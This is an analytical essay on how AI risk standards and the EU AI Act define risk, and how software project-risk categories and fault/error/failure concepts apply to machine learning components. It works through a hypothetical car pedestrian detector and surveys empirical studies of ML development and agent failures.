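Four texts that organisations now use for AI define risk differently. ISO 31000 is a general guide to risk management for any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The EU AI Act is a law that bans some AI systems and sets detailed requirements for those it classes as high-risk.

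| Text | Status | Meaning of risk | Whose losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | voluntary, 2018 edition | effect of uncertainty on objectives | depends on the organisation's objectives |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | voluntary, published in 2023 | same as ISO 31000 | same, with suggested objectives such as safety and fairness |
| NIST framework | voluntary, version 1.0 from 2023 | probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences | people, organisations and ecosystems |
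| EU AI Act | binding, in force since August 2024 | probability of harm combined with its severity | mainly people, through their health, safety and fundamental rights |

The ISO wording that Tan and colleagues use for risk, consequence combined with likelihood, comes from a note in a 2009 vocabulary on how people often express risk. The vocabulary defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and ISO kept that definition when it replaced the vocabulary in 2022. The definition, which Tan and colleagues passed over, is thus closer than the note to the organisational view they criticise.

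Under ISO 31000, a late launch is a risk to the car maker because the company's objectives include launching on time. An injury to a pedestrian counts if the company has made public safety an objective, or if the injury threatens another objective, such as profit. ISO/IEC 23894 suggests objectives that include fairness and environmental impact, and recommends assessing consequences for individuals and society separately from consequences for the business. But it is guidance, so a company can adopt narrower objectives.

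Both the late launch and the injury count as harm in the NIST framework. Harm to people includes harm to individuals, communities and society. Harm to ecosystems includes harm to the natural environment and to connected systems such as supply chains and the financial system. But NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so the car maker could record the full $100,000 of expected harm and still decline to spend $20,000. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) use the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894 as reference points, but note that such frameworks typically lack a common set of measurements for different kinds of AI. The NIST framework's coverage of outside harm is politically contested. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change,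 and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The AI Act comes closest to excluding the developer's own losses. Providers of high-risk systems must look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a late launch doesn't count. They must also reduce those risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Under this rule, a provider could not refuse an effective fix just because someone else would pay for the accident. The car maker would mostly fall outside these provisions, because the EU sets the detailed requirements for AI in cars in its vehicle rules.

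The Act's definition of risk has applied since February 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems start later. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) gives the start dates as August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

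Even when a definition covers the public, most of the work may not concern the public. Schnitzer and colleagues divided the articles on high-risk systems into 87 requirements, which four raters classified. Only a minority directly address sources of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most require the provider to set up a process or produce a document, and one only requires the instructions to include the provider's contact details. Some of the process requirements may still protect people. For example, Schnitzer and colleagues class the duty to run a risk management system as a process requirement, and without that duty a provider might never look for harm to outsiders.

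### Impact assessments and risk assessments

Many researchers and governments concerned about harm to the public have turned to impact assessments instead of risk assessments. According to Tan and colleagues, an impact assessment covers the good and bad consequences of existing or planned projects, while a risk assessment covers the possible bad consequences of planned ones. Algorithmic impact assessments grew out of assessments of social and environmental effects, such as a new dam's effects on the surrounding villages.

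The distinction between planned and existing projects is not very firm, since Tan and colleagues recommend assessing the risks of existing systems and the SEI wanted teams to repeat risk identification throughout a project. A more useful difference is where the assessor starts. An impact assessment usually starts with the people or surroundings that a system might affect, while a risk assessment also examines the system for weaknesses that could lead to those effects.

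An impact assessment of the emergency brake might begin with everyone who uses the road. It could count the lives the brake saves as well as the people it injures, and it might show that cars hit wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians. An engineer would still not know what to change. A risk assessment of the detector might reveal that the training images contain very few wheelchairs, which the engineer could fix. Without the impact assessment, however, the team might never have thought to test for wheelchairs.

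Existing impact assessments vary in who carries them out and how much they cover. The Canadian government's questionnaire for automated decision systems covers social, economic and environmental effects and procedural fairness. Tan and colleagues call it comprehensive, but object that it has no well-defined list of impacts and does not examine the system in detail. Microsoft's Harms Modeling lists 38 types of impact, with sample questions for each. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit includes a worksheet for community members to assess for themselves how a government system affects them.

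Some newer rules use both methods. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires the organisation to assess consequences for individuals, groups and society, and to consider the results in its risk assessment. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, and certain organisations that use those systems, including public bodies, to assess the impact on fundamental rights. Dividing the duties this way makes sense because a provider knows how its system works but may not know whom a particular welfare office will use it on.

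Impact assessments can also miss harm that is hard to measure. Tan and colleagues warn that assessors may define impact as whatever is easy to compute, and that without demographic data, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a system treats a vulnerable group worse. Similarly, the car maker can calculate a separate miss rate for wheelchair users only if someone has labelled which pedestrians in its test images are in wheelchairs.

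## Project-risk categories applied to machine learning work

The SEI taxonomy leaves out most harm to outsiders, but it may still help a team find threats to its own project. For the team building the imaginary pedestrian detector, the attributes that matter most are completeness, validity, testability, non-developmental software, the test environment, configuration management and vendors. All seven are still useful, but only validity, the test environment and vendors keep their 1993 meaning, and the other four have to cover more. The bigger gap is that none of the taxonomy's 194 questions concerns training data or labels.

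### What counts as a pedestrian

Completeness covers requirements that are missing or too vague to derive an acceptance test from. Question 3 is whether anything in the specification is still to be decided. The detector's developers could truthfully answer no, because they have specified a maximum miss rate and the distance at which it applies. But the specification may not define whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle, a passenger climbing out of a parked car or a mannequin on the pavement counts as a pedestrian. Annotators then decide these cases for themselves, and the detector learns a mixture of their decisions.

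A team cannot achieve completeness in the old sense for such a category, but it can check that it has labelling rules for the cases it knows about and a list of conditions, such as rain and darkness, in which the system must meet the required miss rate. A completeness check therefore has to cover the instructions to annotators.

Requirements are valid if, taken together, they describe what the customer wants. This definition applies unchanged to machine learning. If the customer wants a car that brakes for children, a specification that only limits the average miss rate is invalid, just as a payroll specification would be if it omitted overtime.

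Validity can be harder to establish for large language models, which produce text in response to a written instruction (a prompt). Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people at Microsoft who were adding these models to products. One said the hardest thing was deciding what a bug is, which the team had argued about many times. In a later survey at the company, about 37% of respondents reported trouble deciding what a correct answer would be.

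The best comparison does not show that requirements are more uncertain in machine learning than in other software. In *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?*, Wan, Xia and colleagues interviewed 14 people with experience of both, then asked 342 practitioners, 98 of them in machine learning, to rate statements about their own work. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether their requirements were uncertain, but the machine learning group reported more preliminary experiments while collecting requirements. These results are compatible because the car maker can be certain that it wants a miss rate below 2% without knowing whether its data will allow it. In the SEI taxonomy, that doubt belongs under feasibility.

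### Testing and the test environment

The SEI's questions on testability cover whether the software will be easy to test, whether its design includes features that help, and whether testers take part in analysing requirements. The detector is easy to test in one sense, since a computer can run it on 100,000 images overnight, but getting the images and the correct answers takes more work. In the survey by Wan and colleagues, the machine learning group agreed more strongly that collecting test data is laborious. They also reported more use of automated testing tools, although the interviewees had said the opposite.

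Testability therefore has to cover the supply of labelled examples, especially rare ones. If one pedestrian in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, a test set with 100,000 pedestrians contains about 50 wheelchair users. If the detector misses five of them, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 22%.

Language models are also harder to evaluate because many different answers can be acceptable. In the Microsoft survey, about 66% of respondents reported unreliable evaluations, where a test may fail without anyone knowing whether the product is at fault. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers agents, which are systems that use language models to carry out tasks in several steps. It reports 20 case studies and a survey of practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of these systems, 74% relied mainly on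 people to evaluate the output, and 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks. Human evaluation can be very good, for example when a clinician checks a draft before sending it to an insurer, but people have to repeat it whenever the model or the prompt changes.

Some teams have not decided what they are testing for. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 AI product companies connected with a startup accelerator. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and only three had structured test data with automated evaluation. The sample is small and comes from a single network, so the shares may differ elsewhere. The SEI's question 50, on whether the parties have agreed on acceptance criteria for every requirement, would be worth asking these companies.

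The SEI defines an adequate test environment as one with realistic scenarios, data and conditions, which the detector needs. Only the cues for question 46 are out of date. They list data traffic, real-time response, event handling and interaction between users, which mostly concern how much input arrives and when, but the detector's performance also depends heavily on what the input contains. Tan and colleagues compare a cleaning robot in a flat with one in a park, which has to cope with weather, seasons and uneven ground. An emergency brake has to cope with similarly varied conditions.

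In a survey by Wan and colleagues, the machine learning group was less inclined than the others to agree that good test results guarantee good performance in production. At Microsoft, about half of the respondents reported that measurements before release differed from measurements in use. About 42% said they depended on synthetic test data, which teams often generated with language models. Such data may lack the unusual requests that real customers make.

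### Pretrained models as bought-in software

Few teams would train the detector from scratch. In *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019) describe how developers commonly start with a model trained on a general collection of images and continue training it on specialised ones, such as images of pedestrians. The starting model therefore falls under the SEI's attribute for non-developmental software.

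Amershi and colleagues studied practice at Microsoft through 14 interviews, mostly with senior staff, and a survey sent to 4,195 people on internal AI mailing lists, of whom 551 replied. They concluded that machine learning differs from earlier kinds of software in three ways: data are harder to manage than code, models are harder to reuse, and models are harder to keep separate from each other.

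The SEI attribute has to widen to cover the reuse of machine learning models. Engineers can often change how a library behaves by editing its source code, but they can't usefully edit a model's parameters by hand. Adapting a model to a new setting may require new data, retraining and skills that the team lacks, and Amershi and colleagues warn that this can take as much work as building the original.

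Some of the old questions about bought-in software are still useful for machine learning. Question 55 asks whether the customer will accept the vendor's data as proof that a product meets its requirements. If the product is an image-recognition model, a high score on general photographs would be poor proof that it works with a camera behind a wet windscreen.

Many teams that use language models send each request to a vendor's computers and never have a copy of the model. In 17 of the 20 case studies by Pan and colleagues, teams used closed models from vendors, and 70% of the surveyed systems used existing models without further training. According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), an account of an industry meeting on software supply chains, some participants paid for popular models partly so that the vendor would deal with vulnerabilities and licences. Others worried that the vendor would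 train on their data or leak it. The cues for the SEI's question on data rights mention only software and other bought-in items. The question should also cover what the vendor may do with the data it receives.

### Hidden technical debt

Technical debt is the future maintenance work that a team takes on by building something quickly. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on their experience at Google to apply this idea to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They argued that learned components have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and several more. The extra problems are hard to notice because they arise from how parts of a system interact. The paper gives no measurements of how common or costly these problems are.

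One of these problems is entanglement. A model combines its inputs, so a change in one can alter how the model uses all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle and extend it to training settings and data selection. Even fixing a fault can make a model perform worse. Suppose the car maker's camera supplier corrects a fault that made images slightly too dark. The detector learned from dark images, so it may miss more pedestrians after the correction.

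Hand-set thresholds cause similar trouble. For example, a car might brake when its detector reports an object with a confidence score of 0.70 or more. The detector typically gives pedestrians 0.85 and traffic cones 0.60. After retraining, it gives pedestrians 0.95 and cones 0.75. The car now brakes for cones, even though the detector still ranks pedestrians above cones and nobody has changed the braking code.

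Other teams may also use a model's output without telling its developers. If the headlight team starts dimming the beam wherever the detector finds a person, the next version of the detector could cause the headlights to dazzle people or leave the road dark. An SEI interviewer would ask the detector's developers whether the external interfaces are changing, but they couldn't report this one because they wouldn't know it exists.

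Entanglement still seems to be a concern in more recent practice. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes a technology company that maintains its own 92-billion-parameter coding model for more than 100,000 internal developers. Before proposing new data for the next round of training, the team checks whether the data improve the intended skill without unacceptable losses in other skills.

All this widens configuration management, which means recording and controlling the versions of a product's parts. The SEI's glossary defines it broadly enough to include a trained model, but the SEI's question on change control lists only requirements, design, code and documentation. The detector's team must also track images, labels, parameters, training settings and thresholds, and a team using a language model must add its prompts. Amershi and colleagues quote a Microsoft team that tagged every model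 with the data used to train it, and every data set with its origin and the version of the code that extracted it.

Wan and colleagues found no significant difference between machine learning teams and other software teams on whether configuration management is mainly for code. Other software teams may also manage plenty of data, or many machine learning teams may not yet have been controlling theirs. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

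### When a vendor withdraws a model

The SEI's vendor attribute covers dependence on others to deliver and support critical components, but its one question, number 192, mentions only deliveries. A team that bought a compiler in 1993 could keep using it after the vendor stopped supporting it, whereas a team that uses a hosted model loses access on the day the vendor shuts it down.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) searched GitHub for recorded changes in which developers moved away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had withdrawn. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimated that 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date. The median move was 39 days late.

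The claim in Kim's abstract that these applications had already started failing seems too strong. Two people read a sample of the changes and classed only 40% of the genuine late moves as repairs to a product in use. Another 45% looked like planned changes, with no mention of a breakdown. Clear cases of late repair therefore make up roughly a third of all moves, though some developers may not have described the fault. In one case, the program suppressed the error and identified every dog as a golden retriever.

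Longer notice probably helps. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for one service, 13% of moves were late, compared with 86% to 98% for three Anthropic models with 60 to 76 days' notice. But that OpenAI move required developers to rewrite code, which may have encouraged them to plan ahead, and 97% of moves from another OpenAI model were late despite six months' notice. Developers who sent their requests through an intermediate layer designed to make switching models easier were late about as often as everyone else.

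Most of this comes from renting a hosted service, and a company relying on an outside payment service could have the same problem. The vendor attribute therefore keeps its meaning, provided interviewers also ask about the years after delivery. Machine learning adds the risk that a replacement model will answer the same request differently. Pan and colleagues found that some teams kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break their workflows. Yet only 4.5% of the changes in Kim's collection mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, so many developers may not have checked for such differences. The pedestrian detector is less exposed because every car carries its own copy.

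### Questions for the detector team

Three of the SEI's questions could be rewritten like this:

| SEI question, in short | Version for the detector team |
|---|---|
| Is anything in the specification still to be decided? (3) | Which people and objects do the labelling rules leave to the annotator, and how often do two annotators disagree about them? |
| Will the customer accept the vendor's test data? (55) | On which roads, with which cameras and in what weather did the vendor test the pretrained model? |
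| Is the configuration management system adequate? (129) | Which images, labels, settings and threshold produced the detector in the cars we sold last March, and could you train it again? |

The SEI questionnaire lacks some necessary questions. For example, it doesn't cover whether labels come from engineers, subject experts or crowd workers, so an interviewer should ask who drew the boxes, what instructions they had and who checked the results. It also helps to ask whether any test images appear in the training data. One developer interviewed by Wan and colleagues recalled that a junior colleague's model scored 99% before someone noticed that the two sets overlapped extensively.

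This is a serious omission, because practitioners mention data problems most often. Amershi and colleagues divided respondents into three groups by their experience with AI, and all three ranked the availability, collection, cleaning and management of data as their top challenge. Participants in an SEI interview are free to digress, so they might still mention bad labels, but a team that has never doubted its labels is unlikely to bring them up.

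### How much is ordinary software engineering

Sceptics can reasonably argue that most of these problems are old. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) found that most of the challenges it identified centre on communication, documentation, engineering and process, four areas the SEI taxonomy already covers.

The study by Wan and colleagues also gives the sceptics considerable support. Its interviews produced 80 possible differences between machine learning and other software development. Focus groups of practitioners eliminated 49, mostly because over half of the participants saw no obvious difference. The survey found significant differences on 13 of the remaining 31, and two of those contradicted the interviewees.

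The differences were also modest. Wan and colleagues measured them with Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

Here $X$ is the rating given by a randomly chosen machine learning practitioner and $Y$ the rating given by a randomly chosen practitioner from the other group. A value of 0 means neither group tends to give higher ratings, and 1 or −1 means the groups' ratings do not overlap. Twelve of the 13 differences were small by the usual convention, between 0.20 and 0.32 in size. The largest, 0.45, was for needing mathematics and statistics.

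Amershi and colleagues call their three differences fundamental, but their evidence on this point is weaker because they surveyed only people on AI mailing lists and so had no comparison group. The lack of a significant difference in the other survey does not show that the risks are the same, either. Its respondents rated their own work, and a team that has never thought about where its labels came from will not report a problem with them. About three quarters of the respondents also lived in China.

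The sceptics seem to be mostly right about how people organise a project, but less so about data. Machine learning practitioners were more likely to say that the available data limit what their software can do and that processing the data is important to success, and less likely to find it easy to plan their tasks accurately. The SEI's question 144, on whether the schedule is realistic and whether the estimate uses figures from past projects, is still the right one for the detector's managers. But past projects may not help them much because, as one interviewee said, nobody knows whether a target is achievable until the model has finished training.

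## Faults, errors and failures in learned components

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures to explain how a finished system goes wrong, because lists of project risks are of little help there. The best-known definitions of these terms, from Avižienis and colleagues, fit a learned component fairly well, but it is hard to decide what the fault is.

### From a dormant fault to a failure

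A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

Suppose the car's handwritten code calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance to an object by the closing speed, and the programmer forgot that this speed can be zero. The fault is dormant until the car follows another vehicle at exactly the same speed, which activates the fault and makes the division give an infinite value. This does no harm at first, because no collision is coming and the brakes should stay off. But if the code also keeps a running average of recent results, the average becomes infinite too. The infinite average is an error, and if someone then steps into the road, it keeps the brakes off and the system fails.

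Many errors never reach a component's output. Later data may overwrite the wrong value, the system may never use it, or another component may compensate for it. When an error does reach the output, the component has failed, and its failure acts as an external fault on whatever uses that output.

The same steps can lead to a missed pedestrian. Suppose the car maker collected few images at night, so the detector's parameters respond weakly to people in dark clothes. This fault is dormant during the day, until one night a woman in a dark coat steps into the road and her image activates it. The network calculates wrong values from the image, and these values are the error. Her score is 0.40 when it should be above the 0.70 threshold, so the detector has failed. For the braking code, the low score is an external fault, and the brakes stay off. If the next image gets a score of 0.80 while there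 is still time to stop, the emergency brake as a whole doesn't fail.

The chain can include the training images even though they are not in the car, because Avižienis and colleagues also apply it to the creation of a system. The training process failed by producing a weak detector, and that failure put a fault into the car. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) adapts the chain similarly. Limitations in the data or the model's design cause an insufficiency in the model, and certain inputs trigger it and lead to a wrong output. A safety-related failure follows if later processing does not compensate for that output.

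### Classes of fault and ways to deal with them

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, with two options each:

| Viewpoint | Options | Too few night images |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | development or operation | development |
| System boundary | internal or external | internal |
| Cause | natural or human-made | human-made |
| Dimension | hardware or software | software |
| Objective | malicious or non-malicious | non-malicious |
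| Intent | deliberate or non-deliberate | depends on whether anyone chose to leave them out |
| Capability | accident or incompetence | depends on what a competent team would have done |
| Persistence | permanent or transient | permanent, until retraining |

Eight choices between two options give $2^8 = 256$ combinations. Many are impossible. For example, a natural fault such as a worn-out camera sensor cannot be deliberate. Avižienis and colleagues identified 31 likely combinations and sorted them into three partly overlapping groups. Development faults arise while people build or modify the system. Physical faults affect hardware. Interaction faults come from outside the system during use, as when a mechanic enters the wrong camera height in the settings.

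The missing images are difficult to classify from the viewpoints of intent and capability. A fault can be deliberate without being malicious, for example if the car maker skipped night images to save money. People often recognise such a trade-off as a fault only after a failure. Establishing incompetence may require a court or a board of inquiry to decide what a professional should have done, which is harder when the profession has no settled rule for how many night images are enough.

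There are four ways to deal with faults. Fault prevention stops people from introducing faults, for instance with a plan that sets a minimum number of images for each lighting condition. Fault tolerance avoids failures when faults are present. Fault removal reduces the number of faults through testing and repair. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and their likely consequences. Avižienis and colleagues recommend combining all four because none works perfectly.

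Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested fault tolerance on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. A separate program, the monitor, checked whether the detector recognised each pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 scenarios with difficulties such as rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, the detector broke this rule 31 times without giving any warning. The monitor flagged 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in 100 easier scenarios. It caught so many partly because it checked the same rule that defined a failure.

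In the two cases the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a further rule against classifying a pedestrian as a statue. But a monitor in a real car could apply that rule only if it could identify the pedestrian independently of the detector.

### Five candidates for the fault

Suppose the car hits the woman in the dark coat. Investigators could name at least five different faults.

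Bugs in the training code are the easiest case because the concept of a fault carries over unchanged: someone can point to the wrong line and state what it should be. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova et al., 2019) quotes a developer whose program loaded data with the channels in the wrong position but still ran. Correcting the line does not repair the detector, because the developers also have to retrain it.

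A wrong label is also a plain mistake if it breaks the labelling rules, for example if an annotator drew no box around a man in black. It is much less certain that this label caused the accident. The parameters depend on all the images together, and one label in a million may make no difference. The developers could test this by correcting the labels and retraining, but they would have to retrain several times because training usually involves random choices. If seven out of ten detectors trained on the corrected labels recognise the woman, compared with six out of ten trained on the original labels, there is little reason to blame the labels.

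Avižienis and colleagues count an omission, such as leaving out night images, as a fault if someone should have acted. If the car maker's plan required 20,000 night images and the team collected 5,000, this omission is clearly a fault. Without a plan or other standard, "not enough data" could describe almost any learned component, because more data would usually reduce its errors a little.

The training objective, meaning the penalty that training minimises, can be unsuitable even if the code calculates it correctly. Suppose the penalty simply counts missed pedestrians, and training could produce either of these detectors:

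| Detector | Missed by day | Missed at night | Overall, 10% at night | Overall, 50% at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 11% |
| B | 4% | 8% | 4.4% | 6% |

If one in ten training images was taken at night, training will favour A, although B is much better for someone who drives mostly in the evening. The developers could make training favour B by collecting more night images until they make up half of the total, or by keeping the same images and giving each night image nine times the weight of a day image. Investigators could therefore blame either the data or the objective for the same missed pedestrian, and they could not determine which is right by examining the detector.

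The specification may be at fault too. It has to define a pedestrian, and Burton points out that it also has to state how far away or hidden a person may be and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate. If the car maker's specification never mentions darkness, the developers may have built exactly what it describes. But every such specification is incomplete, so its incompleteness explains an accident only if someone can name the missing requirement.

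### Who decides what failed and why

These disputed cases still fit the 2004 definition, because it allows a fault to be a judged or hypothesized cause. Investigators can call the lack of night images the fault without proving that nothing else could have been the cause. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) defines a fault as the root cause of a failure. That definition is harder to apply to the case of the woman in the dark coat, because several causes are about equally plausible.

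Identifying the cause of a failure can take considerable judgement, as research on teams of AI agents shows. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators read records of failed runs and identified the agent responsible and the step where the failure originated. They discussed uncertain cases until all three agreed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement as reasonable, because experts can have different assumptions about the right way to do a task. This seems the better approach when the cause is open to interpretation, since people can also agree because one of them is persuasive. Language models used as judges in *MAESTRO* (2026) also disagreed about the causes of failures, even when they had the same inputs and definitions.

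The definition of failure also covers a service that complies with its specification, if the specification did not adequately describe what the system is for. A single missed pedestrian can therefore count as a failure even within the 7% limit that Borg and colleagues set. Otherwise, the miss might not count as a failure, so there would be no fault to look for.

Khlaaf warns that these terms differ between standards and uses the definitions from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765. In that standard, an error can be a human action, a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software, and a failure is the inability to perform a required function or to perform it within specified limits. Under that definition of failure, a detector within its 7% limit has arguably not failed.

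Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a service failure from a dependability failure, which occurs when a system's service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Missing one pedestrian is then a service failure, while a miss rate of 9% would also be a dependability failure.

The disadvantage of looking beyond the specification is that people may disagree about what a system is for. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise a failure only by its consequences. The disagreement can be permanent when agents act for different people. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the same act can serve one person faithfully and be a failure for another.

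### Can a component fail without a fault?

One could go further and argue that some failures of learned components have no fault behind them:

1. The training code has no bugs, and the labels follow the rules.
2. The developers collected images from every condition in the specification, in sensible proportions.
3. Training found parameters with a low average penalty, as intended.
4. A detector fitted to a finite set of images will, in practice, still miss some people in new images.
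5. The detector can therefore miss a pedestrian although nobody made a mistake and every part is as it should be.

Burton explains that, in car safety, functional safety standards deal with malfunctions, whereas ISO 21448 covers systems whose intended functions are insufficient for some situations.

One possible reply, based on Burton's own model, is to treat the insufficiency in the trained model as the fault. This works only if the insufficiency is more than another name for the miss. Saying that the detector missed the woman because it was insufficient for people like her explains little. But if the developers test it on 500 new images of people in dark clothes and it misses 150, they have found a weakness that they can use to predict other failures and can try to repair.

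*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives a different reply. It says that some faults are specific to machine learning, such as those in a network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set. But it argues that these faults can only make incorrect outputs more frequent, and ordinary programs give incorrect outputs too, so the usual methods of failure analysis still apply. That seems right for working out what happens after a miss, but it does not answer the argument, because a fault that raises the miss rate from 2% to 3% may have nothing to do with a particular missed pedestrian.

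A third possible reply is that releasing a detector with a known miss rate was a deliberate, non-malicious fault. The 2004 definitions allow this reading, but under it nearly every learned component has a fault from release, and calling something a fault no longer helps anyone find what to repair.

The argument seems sound if a fault must be a departure from some rule or plan. It fails under the broader 2004 definition, under which people can nearly always suggest a cause. The concept of a fault therefore still applies to learned components, but its meaning changes. An engineer can find the faulty line in the time-to-collision code, whereas identifying the detector's fault often means judging which reasonable change to the data, objective or specification would have prevented the miss.

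Finding the activating input is also different for a learned component. Avižienis and colleagues describe most of the faults left in large programs as elusive, because they depend on rare combinations of conditions that are hard to reproduce. A detector with fixed parameters misses the woman every time it receives the same image, so the failure is easy to reproduce. But it is hard to work out which features of the image matter, such as the coat, the wet road or the angle of her body.

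### What developers record as faults

Researchers have also catalogued faults from real projects. Humbatova and colleagues found 375 instances of faults specific to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. They sorted the faults into five groups: the structure of the model, the format of its inputs, training, the use of graphics processors, and calls to programming libraries.

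The faults raised in interviews were very different from those found in the online questions, bug reports and code changes. Interviewees mentioned a lack of training data 14 times, but it never came up in the other sources. Wrong labels came up 12 times in interviews and once elsewhere. Without the interviews, the catalogue would have made deep learning look much more like ordinary programming.

Researchers still use these categories, for example in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025). *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) assigns them by comparing faulty code with the corrected version, and finds that one correction can involve several types of fault. Comparing versions is a practical way to identify a fault, but it cannot reveal weaknesses that nobody has fixed.

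Newer catalogues cover agents. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sampled bug reports and fixes from agent software. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) combined failures described in research papers with failures recorded on GitHub. *AgentAsk* (2025) examined messages between agents.

| Catalogue | Material | Categories | Agreement between raters |
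|---|---|---|---|
| Humbatova and colleagues | 1,059 online items, 20 interviews | 92 fault types | 111 of the online items needed discussion |
| Shah and colleagues | 385 faults from 40 projects | 34 fault types, plus symptoms and root causes | kappa 0.83 on which projects to include |
| Li and colleagues | 397 records from papers, 1,196 from GitHub | 65 failure types | kappa 0.61 to 0.79 |
| *AgentAsk* | 824 logs | 4 error types | kappa 0.84 |

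Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 80% of cases and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. In a pilot by Li and colleagues, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, and it rose after they clarified their definitions and rules. Shah and colleagues' figure does not cover the fault labels, which two of them settled by discussion. A high kappa shows only that trained raters apply the labels in the same way, and they could all be wrong about the cause.

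Many of the problems developers report with agents are ordinary software problems. Shah and colleagues traced 28% of faults to mismatched data formats and 22% to changes in other software that the project depended on. Li and colleagues found that 26% of the failures recorded on GitHub came from external tools or services, compared with 3% of those recorded in research papers. Planning failures made up less than 1% of the GitHub records and 8% of the records from papers. The GitHub records may undercount planning failures, because developers may be more likely to notice and report a broken connection than a poor plan.

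Li and colleagues also separate failures that look the same but have different causes. For example, an agent's request to a tool may fail because the agent invented part of the request or because the tool was unavailable. They classify the invented request under agent behaviour, so a developer can see where to intervene. In the 2004 vocabulary, however, the invented request is a failure of the language model and an external fault for the rest of the system, and why the model produced it remains unexplained. When the evidence does not show where a defect entered, the raters record where it first became visible, so some entries describe symptoms rather than causes.

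Categories also depend on the kind of system. Li and colleagues compared their taxonomy with MAST, Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy of 14 ways that teams of agents fail. These concern the system's specification and design, coordination between agents, and checking or ending the work. About 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, although MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination. *AgentAsk* found that one agent's error can spread through a whole team, much as the 2004 chain passes from one component to the next. For agents that each keep their own records, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* leaves out the MAST categories that assume a shared process, such as loss of the conversation history.

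### Retraining as repair

Avižienis and colleagues divide fault removal during development into verification, diagnosis and correction. Developers then repeat the verification to check that the correction had no undesired consequences, such as new faults. This check matters much more for a learned component, because retraining can change any of its parameters.

Suppose the car maker adds night images and tests both versions of the detector on the same 10,000 pedestrians. The old version misses 380 and the new one misses 300. The new version recognises 140 people whom the old one missed, but misses 60 whom the old one recognised. If most of those 60 are children in daylight, the car maker may well keep the old version. The developers therefore have to compare the two versions image by image and group by group, as well as by total misses.

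They also need new test images, because the picture of the woman in the dark coat is no longer a fair test once it is in the training data. Adding more data does not always fix the problem either. One developer interviewed by Humbatova and colleagues said of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images, that "sometimes data augmentation can help, sometimes it can damage".

The car maker could lower the braking threshold at night while it works on a better detector. Avižienis and colleagues recognise such workarounds as a first stage of repair. But a lower threshold also makes the car brake more often for traffic cones. Burton treats this kind of conflict between safety goals as an optimisation problem that developers work on repeatedly until the evidence meets all the criteria. For many applications, he expects them to succeed only by restricting what the system has to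 do, for example by switching off automatic braking for pedestrians in heavy fog.

Fault removal therefore still applies to learned components, but it means something different. A programmer who adds a check for zero closing speed can often show that the division will never cause an error again. After retraining, the car maker can report only that the miss rate for people in dark clothes fell from 30% to 10% on new images, and that it did not rise noticeably in any other group the team tested.

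## Reliability of learned components

A learned component's miss rate on new images measures its reliability, or continuity of correct service. Engineers express reliability as a probability, and the same mathematics applies to learned components. It is harder to collect enough evidence to estimate that probability and to know which driving conditions the estimate applies to.

### Measures of reliability

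For a system that runs continuously, reliability is the probability that it works without failure for a time $t$. If the failure rate $\lambda$ is constant, this is

$$R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

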